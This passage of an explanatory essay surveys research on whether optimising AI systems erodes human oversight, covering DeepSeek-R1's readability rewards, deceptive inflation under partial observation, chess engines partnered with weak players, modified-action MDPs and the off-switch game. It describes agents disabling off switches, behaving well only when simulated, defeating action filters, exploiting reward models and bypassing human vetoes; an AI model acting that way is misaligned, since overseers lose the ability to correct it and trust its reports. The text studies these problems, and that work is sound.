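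DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, faced a simpler version of the trade-off when it trained its reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early model, R1-Zero, which learned by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. The model earned reward for correct answers and for separating its reasoning from its answer, but the content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. DeepSeek left out the usual first stage of training on human examples because it suspected that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". That suspicion is close to premise 2, and DeepSeek based a design choice on it.

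R1-Zero's accuracy on a hard American mathematics competition, AIME 2024, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning was hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek therefore added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language:

language reward = (words in the target language) / (all words)

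DeepSeek added a second reward to the one for the answer, equal to the fraction of words in the target language. If the target is English and 900 of 1,000 words are in English, this reward is 0.9.

To measure how the reward affected performance, DeepSeek trained a smaller model, with seven billion parameters, both with and without it. Without the reward, the model's reasoning mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent and mathematics scores were comparable, but coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer the more readable output.

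Scores from successive stages of the full-size model show larger changes. Dev1 is the model at an early stage, after training on a small set of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The first three rows give the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
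| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1444 | 1534 | 2029 |

The stages differ in much more than readability, so the fall from 77.9 to 59.0 can't be read simply as the effect of making the reasoning readable. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes Dev1's weaker reasoning to the small number of examples. After more training, the final model overtook R1-Zero on AIME and in programming but stayed behind it on the other two tests. The comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining difference, if any, comes from readability.

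Human examples can also hold a model back for reasons other than their readability. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, they often leave out the steps where a person reflects on a solution and verifies it. R1-Zero used words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" five to seven times as often by the end of its training as at the start. A reader can follow a model that stops to check its own work, perhaps more easily than one that copies a polished solution. Some of the gain from dropping human examples may therefore have come from reasoning that was different but at least as easy to check.

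*Think Natively* (2025) found a clearer conflict in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to reason and answer in the language of the question. When the researchers removed the reward for using the right language, accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English, which made its work harder to check for users who don't read English. The researchers also used a reward that drew on the model's own English answers to guide its work in other languages. Removing this reward made the model worse on a combined measure of accuracy and language consistency, so training can apparently recover some of the accuracy lost to the language requirement.

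These experiments measure only whether the words are in a language the reader knows. Reasoning in perfect English can still be impossible to follow, or rest on knowledge the reader lacks. A requirement to explain a plan in English also leaves the AI free to choose any plan. The small loss in performance in the DeepSeek experiment is therefore little evidence of how much the AI would lose by giving up plans that people cannot check.

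### When checking the steps helps

Step-by-step supervision could instead improve performance. A model can reach the right number through two mistakes that cancel out, and training on final answers rewards both mistakes. Someone who checks each step can reward the sound ones and mark where the reasoning went wrong. If steps that people can check are also more often correct, this kind of oversight makes the model better at the task, and premise 2 is false.

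In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Hunter Lightman and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems with human supervision of each step. Kirchner and colleagues call this supervision expensive, and designed their own method to rely on final answers alone. Any gain in accuracy therefore has to be weighed against the human labour it requires.

Developers can reduce the labour by training a reward model to predict human judgements of the steps and score new work automatically. DeepSeek decided against reward models for its reasoning tasks, whether they scored steps or final answers, because it had found that a model under large-scale training learns to exploit the reward model's errors. In a related experiment with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the trained model's performance on programming problems fell.

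The benefit of checking a model's steps depends on the checks staying accurate while the model trains against them. The checks can be accurate early in training and become less accurate later, as the model learns to produce unsound steps that score well.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

A person may understand everything they see and still misjudge the work because they don't see all of it. For example, a coding assistant might run hundreds of commands and leave only a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when developers train an AI on the preferences of people who see only part of its work.

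They compare how valuable the work really is with how valuable it looks to an evaluator who sees only the log. Training on the evaluator's preferences rewards the AI for the second quantity. An AI trained this way can go wrong in two ways:

- It can lead the evaluator to overestimate its work more than they otherwise would. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.
- It can spend effort on preventing the evaluator from underestimating its work, at the expense of the work itself. They call this overjustification.

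They prove that the behaviour selected by such training shows at least one of these faults if it is not the best for the task and the best behaviour would not have looked best to the evaluator. The proof assumes that a given course of events always produces the same log. It also assumes unlimited preference data, so the problem doesn't come from having too few human judgements.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. The student could report on last week's work in fifteen minutes and use the rest to plan the next steps. If the student spends the whole hour on the report, the adviser learns more about the past work but the research suffers.

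#### A worked example

In one of their formal examples, an AI has to install Python, a programming language, and then NumPy, a library for it. Installing Python earns 1 point and installing NumPy earns another 5, but a failed attempt at NumPy loses 1. The default installation writes to the log only if it fails. The AI can instead choose a long log that records success, but the user doesn't want to read it. Suppose that the long log subtracts 1 point when the installation succeeds, and that the chance of success is 50%.

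If the log says nothing about NumPy, the evaluator can't tell whether the AI installed it quietly or never tried. A sceptical evaluator might think there is a 10% chance that it did, and a trusting one 90%. The average values are then:

| What the AI does | True value | Looks to a sceptic like | Looks to a trusting evaluator like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after Python | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Tries NumPy with the default log | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
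| Tries NumPy with the long log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The default installation has the highest true value, but under the sceptical evaluator, training selects the long log and loses half a point. Under the trusting evaluator, training selects the AI that stops after Python, because the evaluator takes silence as a sign of success and stopping there avoids the risk of a visible failure. This choice loses two points. With these values, training switches between the two choices when the evaluator puts the chance of a quiet installation at 30%.

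The default installation never looks best to the evaluator, whatever their level of trust. When it succeeds, it produces the same log as stopping after Python, and when it fails, the evaluator sees the failure. The evaluator's level of trust affects only which worse behaviour the AI learns.

Premises 1 and 2 both hold in this example, since judging from a partial log changes which behaviour wins and lowers task performance. Overjustification lowers performance by giving the evaluator more information than they want, but it doesn't reduce their influence. Deceptive inflation does, because it misinforms them and so makes their later decisions less useful. The drift towards less human influence expected under Premise 3 therefore happens in this example only when the evaluator is too trusting.

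The AI in this example is also not aligned, because it has learned to pursue what looks good to the evaluator. An aligned AI would install NumPy with the default log and accept that its work may look worse than it is. The drawback comes from using the evaluator's judgement as the goal of training, so the example can't show that an AI with the right goal would face the same pressure.

Lang and colleagues tested a remedy in simulation by giving the learning algorithm an exact description of what the evaluator could see and what the evaluator believed about the rest, so that it could infer what the evaluator valued. This produced the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed, including a sceptical and a trusting evaluator in the NumPy task. In the fourth case, the evaluator's preferences did not contain enough information to identify the goal. The researchers attributed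 one of the three successes to luck, because the theory predicted the same ambiguity there. Real developers would rarely know an evaluator's beliefs so exactly. However, when the preferences do contain enough information, small errors in the description lead to only small errors in the inferred goal.

### Correcting the reviewer's picture of the plan

Researchers in human-aware planning, who study how robots and software can plan around people, have treated a similar problem as a choice between two options. A robot can choose an explicable plan, which is close to what an observer expects but may be worse than the robot's best plan. Or it can keep its best plan and explain why the observer's expectations were mistaken.

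Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues developed the second approach in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). The AI and the person often have different models of the task, such as what each action requires and what it does. In their approach, an explanation suggests changes to the person's model so that the AI's plan is also the best plan in the changed model. In the web page example, the reviewer may prefer to compress the images because they think images take up most of the loading time. If the AI shows them that a database query takes up most of it, they can see why the database needs work.

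This would avoid the loss in premise 2, because the AI keeps its best plan and the reviewer still approves it for good reasons. However, *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (2017) points out that communication can take too much effort, and that sometimes no explicable plan exists either. It therefore proposes a balance between the two approaches. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) expresses this as a search for a plan π and an explanation E that together minimise

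α · C(π) + β · C(E)

Here C(π) is the cost of carrying out the plan, C(E) is the cost of the explanation, and α and β are their weights. The plan must be the best one in the person's model after they hear the explanation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that C(π) is the hours the work takes, C(E) is the number of facts the AI has to correct, and β is 1. Fully reorganising the database takes 10 hours but needs four corrections before the reviewer sees it as best. Partially reorganising it takes 12 hours and needs one correction. Compressing the images and adding some temporary storage takes 15 hours and needs none. If α is 0.25, the totals αC(π) + βC(E) are 6.5, 4 and 3.75, so the AI chooses compression and temporary storage. If α is 1, they are 14, 13 and 15, so it chooses the partial reorganisation. If α is 2, they are 24, 25 and 30, so it chooses the full reorganisation and explains all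 four facts.

In this example, the AI explains more when hours of work matter more relative to explanation. Stronger optimisation for the task therefore leads it to inform the reviewer better, which is the opposite of premise 3. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) gives a general version of this result for its own form of the trade-off. If the weight on the plan's quality equals the number of facts on which the two models differ, the method keeps the AI's best plan and finds the shortest explanation that justifies it. But the formula leaves out the option of giving the reviewer nothing to decide, so we can't use it to work out whether an AI would prefer that.

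The formula also understates the burden of explanation on people, because *Balancing Explicability and Explanation* leaves out the mental effort that the AI's choices demand of them. Four short corrections may take a reviewer far longer to absorb than to read. The shortest explanation is not always the most useful, either. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that several explanations can be equally short, and that users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

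Another difficulty for oversight is that the definition requires the plan to look best after the explanation, but doesn't require the person to be able to verify the facts in the explanation. The explanation makes a reviewer better at judging the plan if they can measure the database query themselves, but if they have to take the AI's word for it, they are only trusting the explanation instead of the plan.

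## What an AI learns when someone else sometimes acts in its place

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess experiment very close to Murfet's game. It paired a strong engine with a much weaker one, and a coin flip before each move decided which one played. The two engines could not consult each other. The experiment bears on premise 3 because it shows how a strong engine changes its play when it has to allow for a weak partner's moves.

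### A strong engine with a weak partner

Both sides in these games were teams of this kind. The strong player on the opposing team was Leela, a superhuman open-source chess engine based on AlphaZero. Leela learned by playing ordinary chess against itself, so it doesn't account for having a partner. The weak player on both teams was Maia, a neural network that imitates human players on the website Lichess. This version imitates players rated about 1100, roughly the site's 20th percentile.

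Hamade and colleagues built three engines that take the partner into account:

- The tree engine is Maia with a search added. It explores future positions using Maia's own predictions and evaluations, so it expects everyone to play like Maia.
- The expector tests each of its most promising moves by simulating the opponents' reply and its own team's next move. It does this for all four ways the next two coin flips could fall, using copies of the other three players, and picks the move with the highest average chance of winning.
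- The attuned engine is Leela after further training on games between teams of Leela and Maia.

The table gives each engine's score, counting a draw as half a win.

| Engine | With Maia, against Leela and Maia | Alone, against Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 12.5% |

All three beat Leela when both sides had a weak partner, but lost badly to it in ordinary chess. Being closer to Maia's level doesn't fully explain their success, because a team with Maia in both roles scored only 7.5%.

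The researchers also measured how much each move reduced the mover's chance of winning, according to Leela's evaluation. The expector's own moves lost 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But the expector's partner, Maia, lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for the identical copy of Maia that partnered Leela. The coin gave both players on a team about the same number of turns, so the 0.84 points saved on each of the weak player's moves outweighed the extra 0.21 lost on each of the strong player's.

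This supports one part of Murfet's story. An engine whose only objective is to win will choose moves that work better when a weaker player may have to continue, even if other moves are best in ordinary chess.

However, some of the 0.84 points came from making Leela's partner play worse. Hamade and colleagues built one version of the expector that could only help its own partner and another that could only trick the opposing one. The tricking version looked no further than the opponents' next move and scored 62.5%. The helping version assumed that Leela would always make the opponents' next move, so it could not plan to exploit the opposing Maia, and it scored 57.0%. The researchers suspect that tricking is easier because the weak opponent may move immediately, whereas the expector's own partner can move only after an opponent has replied.

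Only one side in Murfet's game has a weak player, so there is no weak opponent to trick. The 57.0% result is therefore a better guide to that game than the 66.5% result. It still shows a benefit from accounting for a partner, but a much smaller one.

### Partners the engines did not know

The expector had an exact copy of its partner, but no AI has an exact copy of a human overseer. To see how much this mattered, the researchers tested the expector with 23 models that each imitated a particular Lichess player rated between 1400 and 1900. Instead of copies of these models, the expector used the general version of Maia closest to each player's rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it did significantly better than Leela with 18 of the 23 models. The results for the other five were inconclusive.

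The expector scored much higher when it predicted its partner using a model of that individual player instead of a general version of Maia. When the partner was a model of one 1650-rated player, the expector's score rose from 57% to 68%. For a 1950-rated player, it rose from 53% to 66.5%.

The engines failed when their partner's style was very different from that of the partner they were designed for. The researchers weakened Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, until it played about as well as Maia, and used it as the weak player. The expector designed for Maia then scored only 44%, worse than if it had played like Leela and made no allowance for its partner. An expector designed for the weakened Stockfish scored 55%.

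This matters for premise 3 because helping a partner requires predicting what they will do, while restricting them requires less knowledge. If none of the queen's moves can affect the result, the AI doesn't need to know which one the human will choose. An AI that works with many unfamiliar reviewers might therefore find it easier to limit their influence than to adapt to each of them. The chess experiments don't test this, but they show that adapting to the wrong partner can lead to worse results.

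All the partners were engines, including the 23 that imitated real players. A person might learn from a strong partner over several games, or notice that they had nothing useful to do. Hamade and colleagues call games with human players a natural next step.

### Did the partner have less to decide?

The weak partner's smaller losses could have come about in two ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Maia has ten legal moves and nine of them would each reduce its team's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. The strong engine could steer toward a position where the one good move is easy to find, or toward one where all ten moves are equally good. Maia's average loss falls in both cases, but its choice still matters a great deal in the first position and doesn't matter at all in the second, as with Murfet's boxed-in queen.

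Hamade and colleagues did not measure how many options the partner had or how much depended on its choice, so we can't tell from their experiment which of these happened. A follow-up could compare the winning chances after the best and worst legal moves at each of the partner's turns. If the gap were smaller for the expector's partner than for Leela's in comparably strong positions, that would be evidence that the expector was reducing its partner's influence.

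Another possible measure is "empowerment", which *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies to coding assistants. It is the channel capacity between a sequence of a person's actions and the state that follows, or roughly how much control the person has over what happens next. The channel capacity is two bits if four actions lead reliably to four different states, and zero if they all lead to the same state. For chess, the measure would have to use the result of the game instead of the position, because a boxed-in queen with four harmless moves can reach four different positions without changing who wins.

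The expector is also poorly suited to deliberately limiting its partner's influence. Murfet's example involves arranging pieces over several turns, but the expector looks only as far as its team's next move, and it did not help its partner beyond that. The tree and attuned engines had a longer-term effect. Their partners outplayed the opposing Maia by 0.56 and 0.37 points per move, respectively, even when neither team's strong player had made either of the previous two moves. These engines may have been limiting their partners' influence or reaching positions that were easier to play.

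A second game in the same study, "hand and brain" chess, comes closer to answering the question because the strong engine can restrict its partner. The engine, as the brain, chooses a type of piece, and Maia, as the hand, chooses a move with it. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays the brain, he often picks weaker moves that he thinks suit his partner better.

The tree engine scored highest here, at 60%, and overruled Maia less often than Leela did. In about 30% of cases, it made Maia move a different type of piece from the one Maia would have chosen, compared with 41% for Leela in the same games.

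This is weak evidence against premise 3, since the tree engine is built from Maia and would tend to make similar choices anyway. Its advantage also seems to have come partly from tricking the opponents. Never overruling Maia would not have been best either, because Maia scored only 40% when it chose all its own moves. When the strong engine chose a different piece, the choice saved 4 to 6 points if Maia then played the intended move and lost 1 to 2 points if Maia played another move with that piece.

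### When a supervisor can change the action

In the chess experiment, the strong engine could not affect how often its partner moved. But overseers usually intervene because of something the AI has done or seems about to do, so an AI may be able to influence whether they intervene. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) develops a model that includes this possibility.

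The analysis starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. The policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent chooses action a in state s.

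A modified-action Markov decision process adds one more element:

P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π

If nobody intervenes, P_A equals π(a | s). If a supervisor blocks a dangerous action half the time, that action has half its probability under the agent's policy. P_A can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects how the agent would behave elsewhere before letting it continue. It also covers unintended changes, such as a damaged robot arm that no longer moves as instructed.

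An agent that loses reward when its actions are changed might steer towards situations where changes are less likely or less restrictive, for example by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call a tendency to learn this an adversarial state incentive. The agent might instead adjust its policy so that the supervisor doesn't step in now, for example by appearing easier to interpret than it is. They call a tendency to learn this an adversarial policy incentive.

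Boxing in the queen is an example of the state incentive. An earlier experiment by William Saunders and colleagues is an example of the policy incentive, because the agent learned to produce inputs that defeated an automatic filter on its actions. The word "adversarial" describes the effect on the supervisor, and the agent need not have any aim other than reward.

### Why some learning methods ignore overrides

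Whether an agent learns to avoid supervision depends on how it learns. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a coding agent submits finished work for review. It earns 10 points if the reviewer accepts the work, but half the time the reviewer overrides the submission and discards the work, which earns nothing. Before the review, the agent could lose 1 point to document the work, which would cut the chance of an override to 5%, or lose 2 points to switch the review off.

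To choose between these, the agent needs to estimate what it is worth to arrive at the review. Many methods do this by adding the immediate reward R to the estimated value Q of an action a′ in the next state s′. They differ in which action they use:

- Q-learning uses the best action: R + γ · max Q(s′, a′).
- Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy: R + γ · Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from π.
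- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was carried out: R + γ · Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from P_A.

In the example, submitting earned 10 points every time it went ahead. When the reviewer overrode the agent, the agent recorded the zero as the result of discarding the work, not submitting it. Q-learning values the review at 10 points because submitting is the best action there. Virtual Sarsa gives the same value once the agent has settled on submitting. Empirical Sarsa gives 5 because it includes the times when the reviewer discarded the work.

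Direct reward maximisation doesn't estimate the value of separate actions. It tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most, so its results reflect every override. Evolution strategies work this way. If γ is 1, the options compare as follows:

| What the agent does before the review | Value under Q-learning or virtual Sarsa | Value under empirical Sarsa or direct maximisation |
|---|---|---|
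| Nothing | 10 | 5 |
| Documents the work | 9 | 8.5 |
| Switches off the review | 8 | 8 |

An agent trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa goes straight to the review, as if the reviewer would never intervene. An agent trained with either of the other methods documents its work. The learning method determines whether the agent responds to the overseer, but how it responds also depends on the penalties. If documentation lost the agent 2 points instead of 1, the agent that now documents its work would switch off the review instead.

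Langlois and Everitt prove that the policies Q-learning and virtual Sarsa aim for are exactly those that would be best if nobody ever changed an action. These methods give the agent neither of the two adversarial incentives, while direct maximisation can give it both. Empirical Sarsa takes into account overrides of later actions but treats the current action as certain to go ahead, so the agent may learn to alter the situation but not to disguise what it is doing now. Empirical Sarsa's equations also sometimes have no solution, and then it has no stable policy.

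The proof extends *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), in which Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied interruptions that temporarily replace an agent's policy with a fixed one. According to Langlois and Everitt, that paper showed that Q-learning and a variant of Sarsa called Safe Sarsa ignore such interruptions, while ordinary Sarsa doesn't. The newer proof covers any change to the agent's actions, including changes that depend on its policy.

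To learn these policies, however, an agent must keep experiencing every action in every state. A supervisor who always blocks an action prevents this, much as a fixed ban did in Chen's grid. The proofs also assume that the agent stores a separate value for each action in each state, which is possible only in small, simple environments.

### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested the methods on two small grid worlds devised by Jan Leike and colleagues. In one, the agent has to reach a goal but must pass a square where a supervisor stops it for good half the time. Pressing a button first disables the interruption. (This is a different model from the "off-switch game", which is about a robot that is uncertain what a person wants.)

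In the other grid world, a bottle of whisky stands on the direct route to the goal. The agent gets a small reward for drinking it, but afterwards 90% of its moves are replaced by random ones that tend to take it away from the goal.

Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Those trained with empirical Sarsa or an evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. Virtual Sarsa's result was less stable than the others: some runs alternated between strategies, and the share that disabled the off switch rose at the end of training, which the researchers attributed to a fixed learning rate.

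No method behaved well in both worlds because the supervisor and the whisky both replace the action the agent chose. A method that ignores one replacement will ignore the other, so an agent that can't learn to avoid its supervisor also can't learn to avoid damaging itself with the whisky.

Developers can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing what to record. If they record the move that the drunk agent chose, rather than the random one that replaced it, the agent learns that its moves work badly after it drinks whisky. A Q-learning agent would then avoid the whisky. Developers could still record the supervisor's replacement actions in the usual way, so that the agent ignores those. This works only if the change depends on what the agent would do in its current state, so it fails when a supervisor intervenes because of how the agent would behave elsewhere.

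The choice of learning method may therefore remedy the effect in premise 3. It seems most useful when people supervise an agent only during training. For example, a driving agent that a supervisor keeps on the road should learn to stay there without relying on corrections.

The remedy reduces task performance somewhat. An agent that ignores overrides keeps being interrupted when it could have planned ahead, like the car in the shielding experiment that learned to drive without its shield. In the review example, it earns 5 points on average when it could have earned 8.5 by documenting its work. The agent has no reason to switch off the review or to help the reviewer, so developers would have to encourage documentation in some other way, such as rewarding it directly.

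The off-switch world is the clearest example of premise 3 so far, since the agent disables its supervision only because that helps with the task. But the supervisor interrupts at random and never prevents a mistake, and the agent can't explain itself, as in Murfet's game. The reward also doesn't depend on whether anyone wants the off switch to work, so the experiment can't show what an aligned agent would do.

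In another test, a supervisor judged the agent by simulating it. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation but exploit a flaw in the reward when it was not being simulated.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise a problem with the diagrams that Langlois and Everitt used to identify incentives. These diagrams show which parts of a situation affect which others, but the same diagram can fit systems with different incentives. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the method is reliable only if the parts of the system that aren't making decisions work in a fixed way. A reviewer who becomes stricter after seeing what the AI does would break this condition, unless the diagram treated the reviewer as a second agent. The problem affects the labels more than the results, because the experiments and the proofs about what each method learns don't depend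 on the diagrams.

Kenton and colleagues also redraw the model to show that when the agent chooses an action, it doesn't see whether the supervisor will override it. The agent's policy can still reflect how often overrides happen, because it adapts to them during training. They note that most reinforcement learning agents would change their policy only if retrained.

### Do language models learn to allow for overrides?

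Developers rarely train language models with any of these four methods. They often use policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely if it led to a better reward than usual. Langlois and Everitt tried one such method, REINFORCE, in a small test with three options worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment tended to carry out the options that the agent was least likely to choose.

Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa settled on the option worth 1 but earned −0.46 on average, because the environment usually carried out one of the other two options instead. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst option and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost equally between the two better options and earned −0.54, so it neither ignored the changes to its actions nor learned to use them. The researchers left explaining its behaviour precisely to future work.

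What a language model learns here may depend heavily on what its training data record, as in the whisky example. When a user refuses a coding assistant's command, the transcript normally contains both the proposed command and the refusal. If training then links the final reward to the proposed command, it treats a refusal as one possible outcome of the proposal. A policy-gradient method would make the model favour proposals that turn out well after allowing for refusals. In this respect the method would resemble direct reward maximisation more than Q-learning, and the conditions for premise 3 would hold. This is an inference from how the methods work, not an experimental result.

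#### Models whose suggestions others may ignore

Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, reach a different conclusion about some common training methods. They apply the modified-action model to a language model that joins a group discussion and prompts the members to rethink. The members may reinterpret its suggestions or ignore them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. They prove that a model trained with DPO, or with a related method called IPO, has a policy that is optimal only if nobody modifies its suggestions.

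The next experiment tested several models on a logic puzzle. A group sees four cards, such as D, A, 4 and 7, and must decide which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7. Other language models played the group members. In one condition they discussed the puzzle normally, and in another they were told to acknowledge each suggestion but not act on it.

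The table shows the percentage of groups that got exactly the right answer and the average score with partial credit. PPO is a policy-gradient method. FAAF is designed for this kind of discussion and trains the model to take account of disagreements in the group.

| Training method | Right answer, normal | Right answer, suggestions ignored | Partial credit, normal | Partial credit, suggestions ignored |
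|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.8 | 42.8 | 83.1 | 79.4 |
| IPO | 35.2 | 39.1 | 82.5 | 77.4 |
| PPO | 40.9 | 38.2 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| FAAF | 48.5 | 52.6 | 85.1 | 84.4 |

The partial-credit scores fit the theory, since DPO lost 3.7 points and IPO lost 5.1 when the group ignored their suggestions, while FAAF lost only 0.7. But groups advised by the DPO and IPO models got the exact answer at least as often when they ignored the suggestions. FAAF also did better than the others when the group behaved normally, so its lead can't be due only to a smaller drop when suggestions are ignored.

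The training data may also have led DPO and IPO to account for overrides more than the theory assumes. A simulated group responded to each candidate suggestion and rated how much it helped with the task, so the ratings could already reflect how the group would treat a suggestion.

The experiment tests whether a model remains useful when a group changes or ignores its proposals. The models could not stop the group from doing this, and nobody measured whether they tried to make the group's choices matter less.

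#### Models that learn when to stop listening

In *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) reverse the roles, so the trained model works on the task while another agent intervenes with suggestions, some of them misleading. They argue that standard training, including DPO and PPO, inclines models to ignore interventions that may be well meant.

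Their theory supports a weaker claim. It extends the result about Q-learning to PPO, which belongs to a class, policy-gradient methods, that Langlois and Everitt had left open. But it concludes only that standard training generally falls short of the best policy, which could mean that the model follows suggestions too little or too much. In their own example, a naive model follows them too much. The cards are U, S, 8 and 9, and the right choice is U and 9, but the partner suggests turning over the 8 and the naive model accepts. The model in their set-up also reads each suggestion before it acts and always makes the final choice, so the other agent can advise it but can't override it.

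Their remedy is more relevant to Murfet's argument than their theory. Alongside the task reward and the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, they add a second penalty:

objective = task reward − λ₁ · (distance from the reference model) − λ₂ · (distance from the model's own behaviour when told that the suggestion will not help)

Both distances are KL divergences, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their strength. The last term penalises the model for letting a suggestion change its behaviour, but the model will still follow a suggestion if the gain in task reward is large enough. Nath and Krishnaswamy say that a robust collaborator "knows when to stop listening", and they report that models trained this way do better on average at the task and at reaching agreement with their partners.

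This design deliberately creates something close to premise 3. The researchers improved task performance with a fallible partner by training the model to give the partner's input less influence unless it helped. The training discourages the model from following unhelpful suggestions, but gives it no reason to prevent its partner from speaking or to make later suggestions harder to act on. It also reduces the influence of only the unhelpful input, whereas Murfet's boxed-in queen makes the human's good moves as ineffective as the bad ones.

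#### Models that can ask

A language model can also ask for more human input, which the agents in the grid worlds could not do. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI working on a task with software tools chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. Both learn from the results. A language model with about 30 billion parameters plays each role, so the "human" is simulated here too.

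In one of the tasks, the user's instructions don't make clear who is on a guest list or how long some people should have access. Better planning can't settle these questions, because the answers depend on what the user wants. Asking can therefore improve the result even if the user is worse than the AI at everything else. This doesn't happen in Murfet's game, where both partners know that the aim is to win and the human has no information that the AI lacks. The push towards less human input should be weakest on tasks like the guest-list one, and strongest where the goal is fully specified and people contribute only their skill.

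## When a fully aligned assistant limits what people see or decide

Premise 4 of Murfet's argument is that an AI will tend to reduce people's influence even if it is aligned. Assistance games are a better test of this than the grid worlds. They are mathematical models in which a human and an AI receive the same payoff, which depends on preferences that only the human knows. The AI has to infer these preferences, usually from the human's actions. The AI is aligned by definition, so if the best possible AI still limits what the human can see or decide, misaligned goals can't be the cause.

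### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a very small game of this kind. A robot is considering an action with a value to the human, U, that it doesn't know for certain. It can do one of three things:

- act at once and bypass the human, which yields U
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can allow it or switch the robot off
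- switch itself off, which yields 0.

A human who never makes mistakes allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so waiting for the human yields the average of max(U, 0). Without the human, the robot must either act or switch itself off, and the better of these yields max(average U, 0). Waiting is never worse, because the human can choose separately for each value of U, while the robot has to make one choice for all of them. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, even if one is very unlikely.

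Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, where p is at least one half. If the assistant acts alone, the expected value is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. If it waits for a human who never makes errors, the expected value is 10p, because the human vetoes the action whenever it would be harmful. The veto is therefore worth 10(1 − p), which is 4 points if p is 0.6 but only half a point if p is 0.95.

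This reasoning requires the human's decision to depend on U. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options. The supervisor in the off-switch grid world did press the switch at random. An AI that shared the human's payoff would have disabled that switch too, unless the payoff included a reward for leaving it alone.

### How often the human may be wrong

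Now suppose the human judges wrongly with probability e. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting gives

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

This is more than 20p − 10 only if e is below 1 − p.

| Chance that the action is good (p) | Acting alone | Waiting for an error-free human | Waiting is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
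| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |

Since 1 − p is also the robot's error rate when it acts alone, the robot should defer only to someone who errs less often than it does. As it gets better at predicting what people want, fewer people meet that standard. This supports premise 4, because the robot bypasses the human purely for the human's benefit.

The threshold also depends on the stakes. If a bad action did 100 points of damage instead of 10, a robot with p = 0.95 should wait for anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time. The threshold falls if asking uses up the human's time. With the original stakes and p = 0.95, a half-point penalty for asking cancels the benefit of asking even an error-free human. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the main results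 of the original game depend on human feedback being free.

People also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by setting the probability that the human allows an action at 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means a less reliable human. If β is 10, the human decides wrongly 38% of the time when U is 5 or −5, but only 5% of the time when U is 30 or −30. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

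σ² · s − |μ| · C

Here s is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U, and C is the chance that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions track the action's real value. The second is the value the overrides would lose if they were random. As the robot becomes more certain, σ² shrinks and the second term comes to outweigh the first. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

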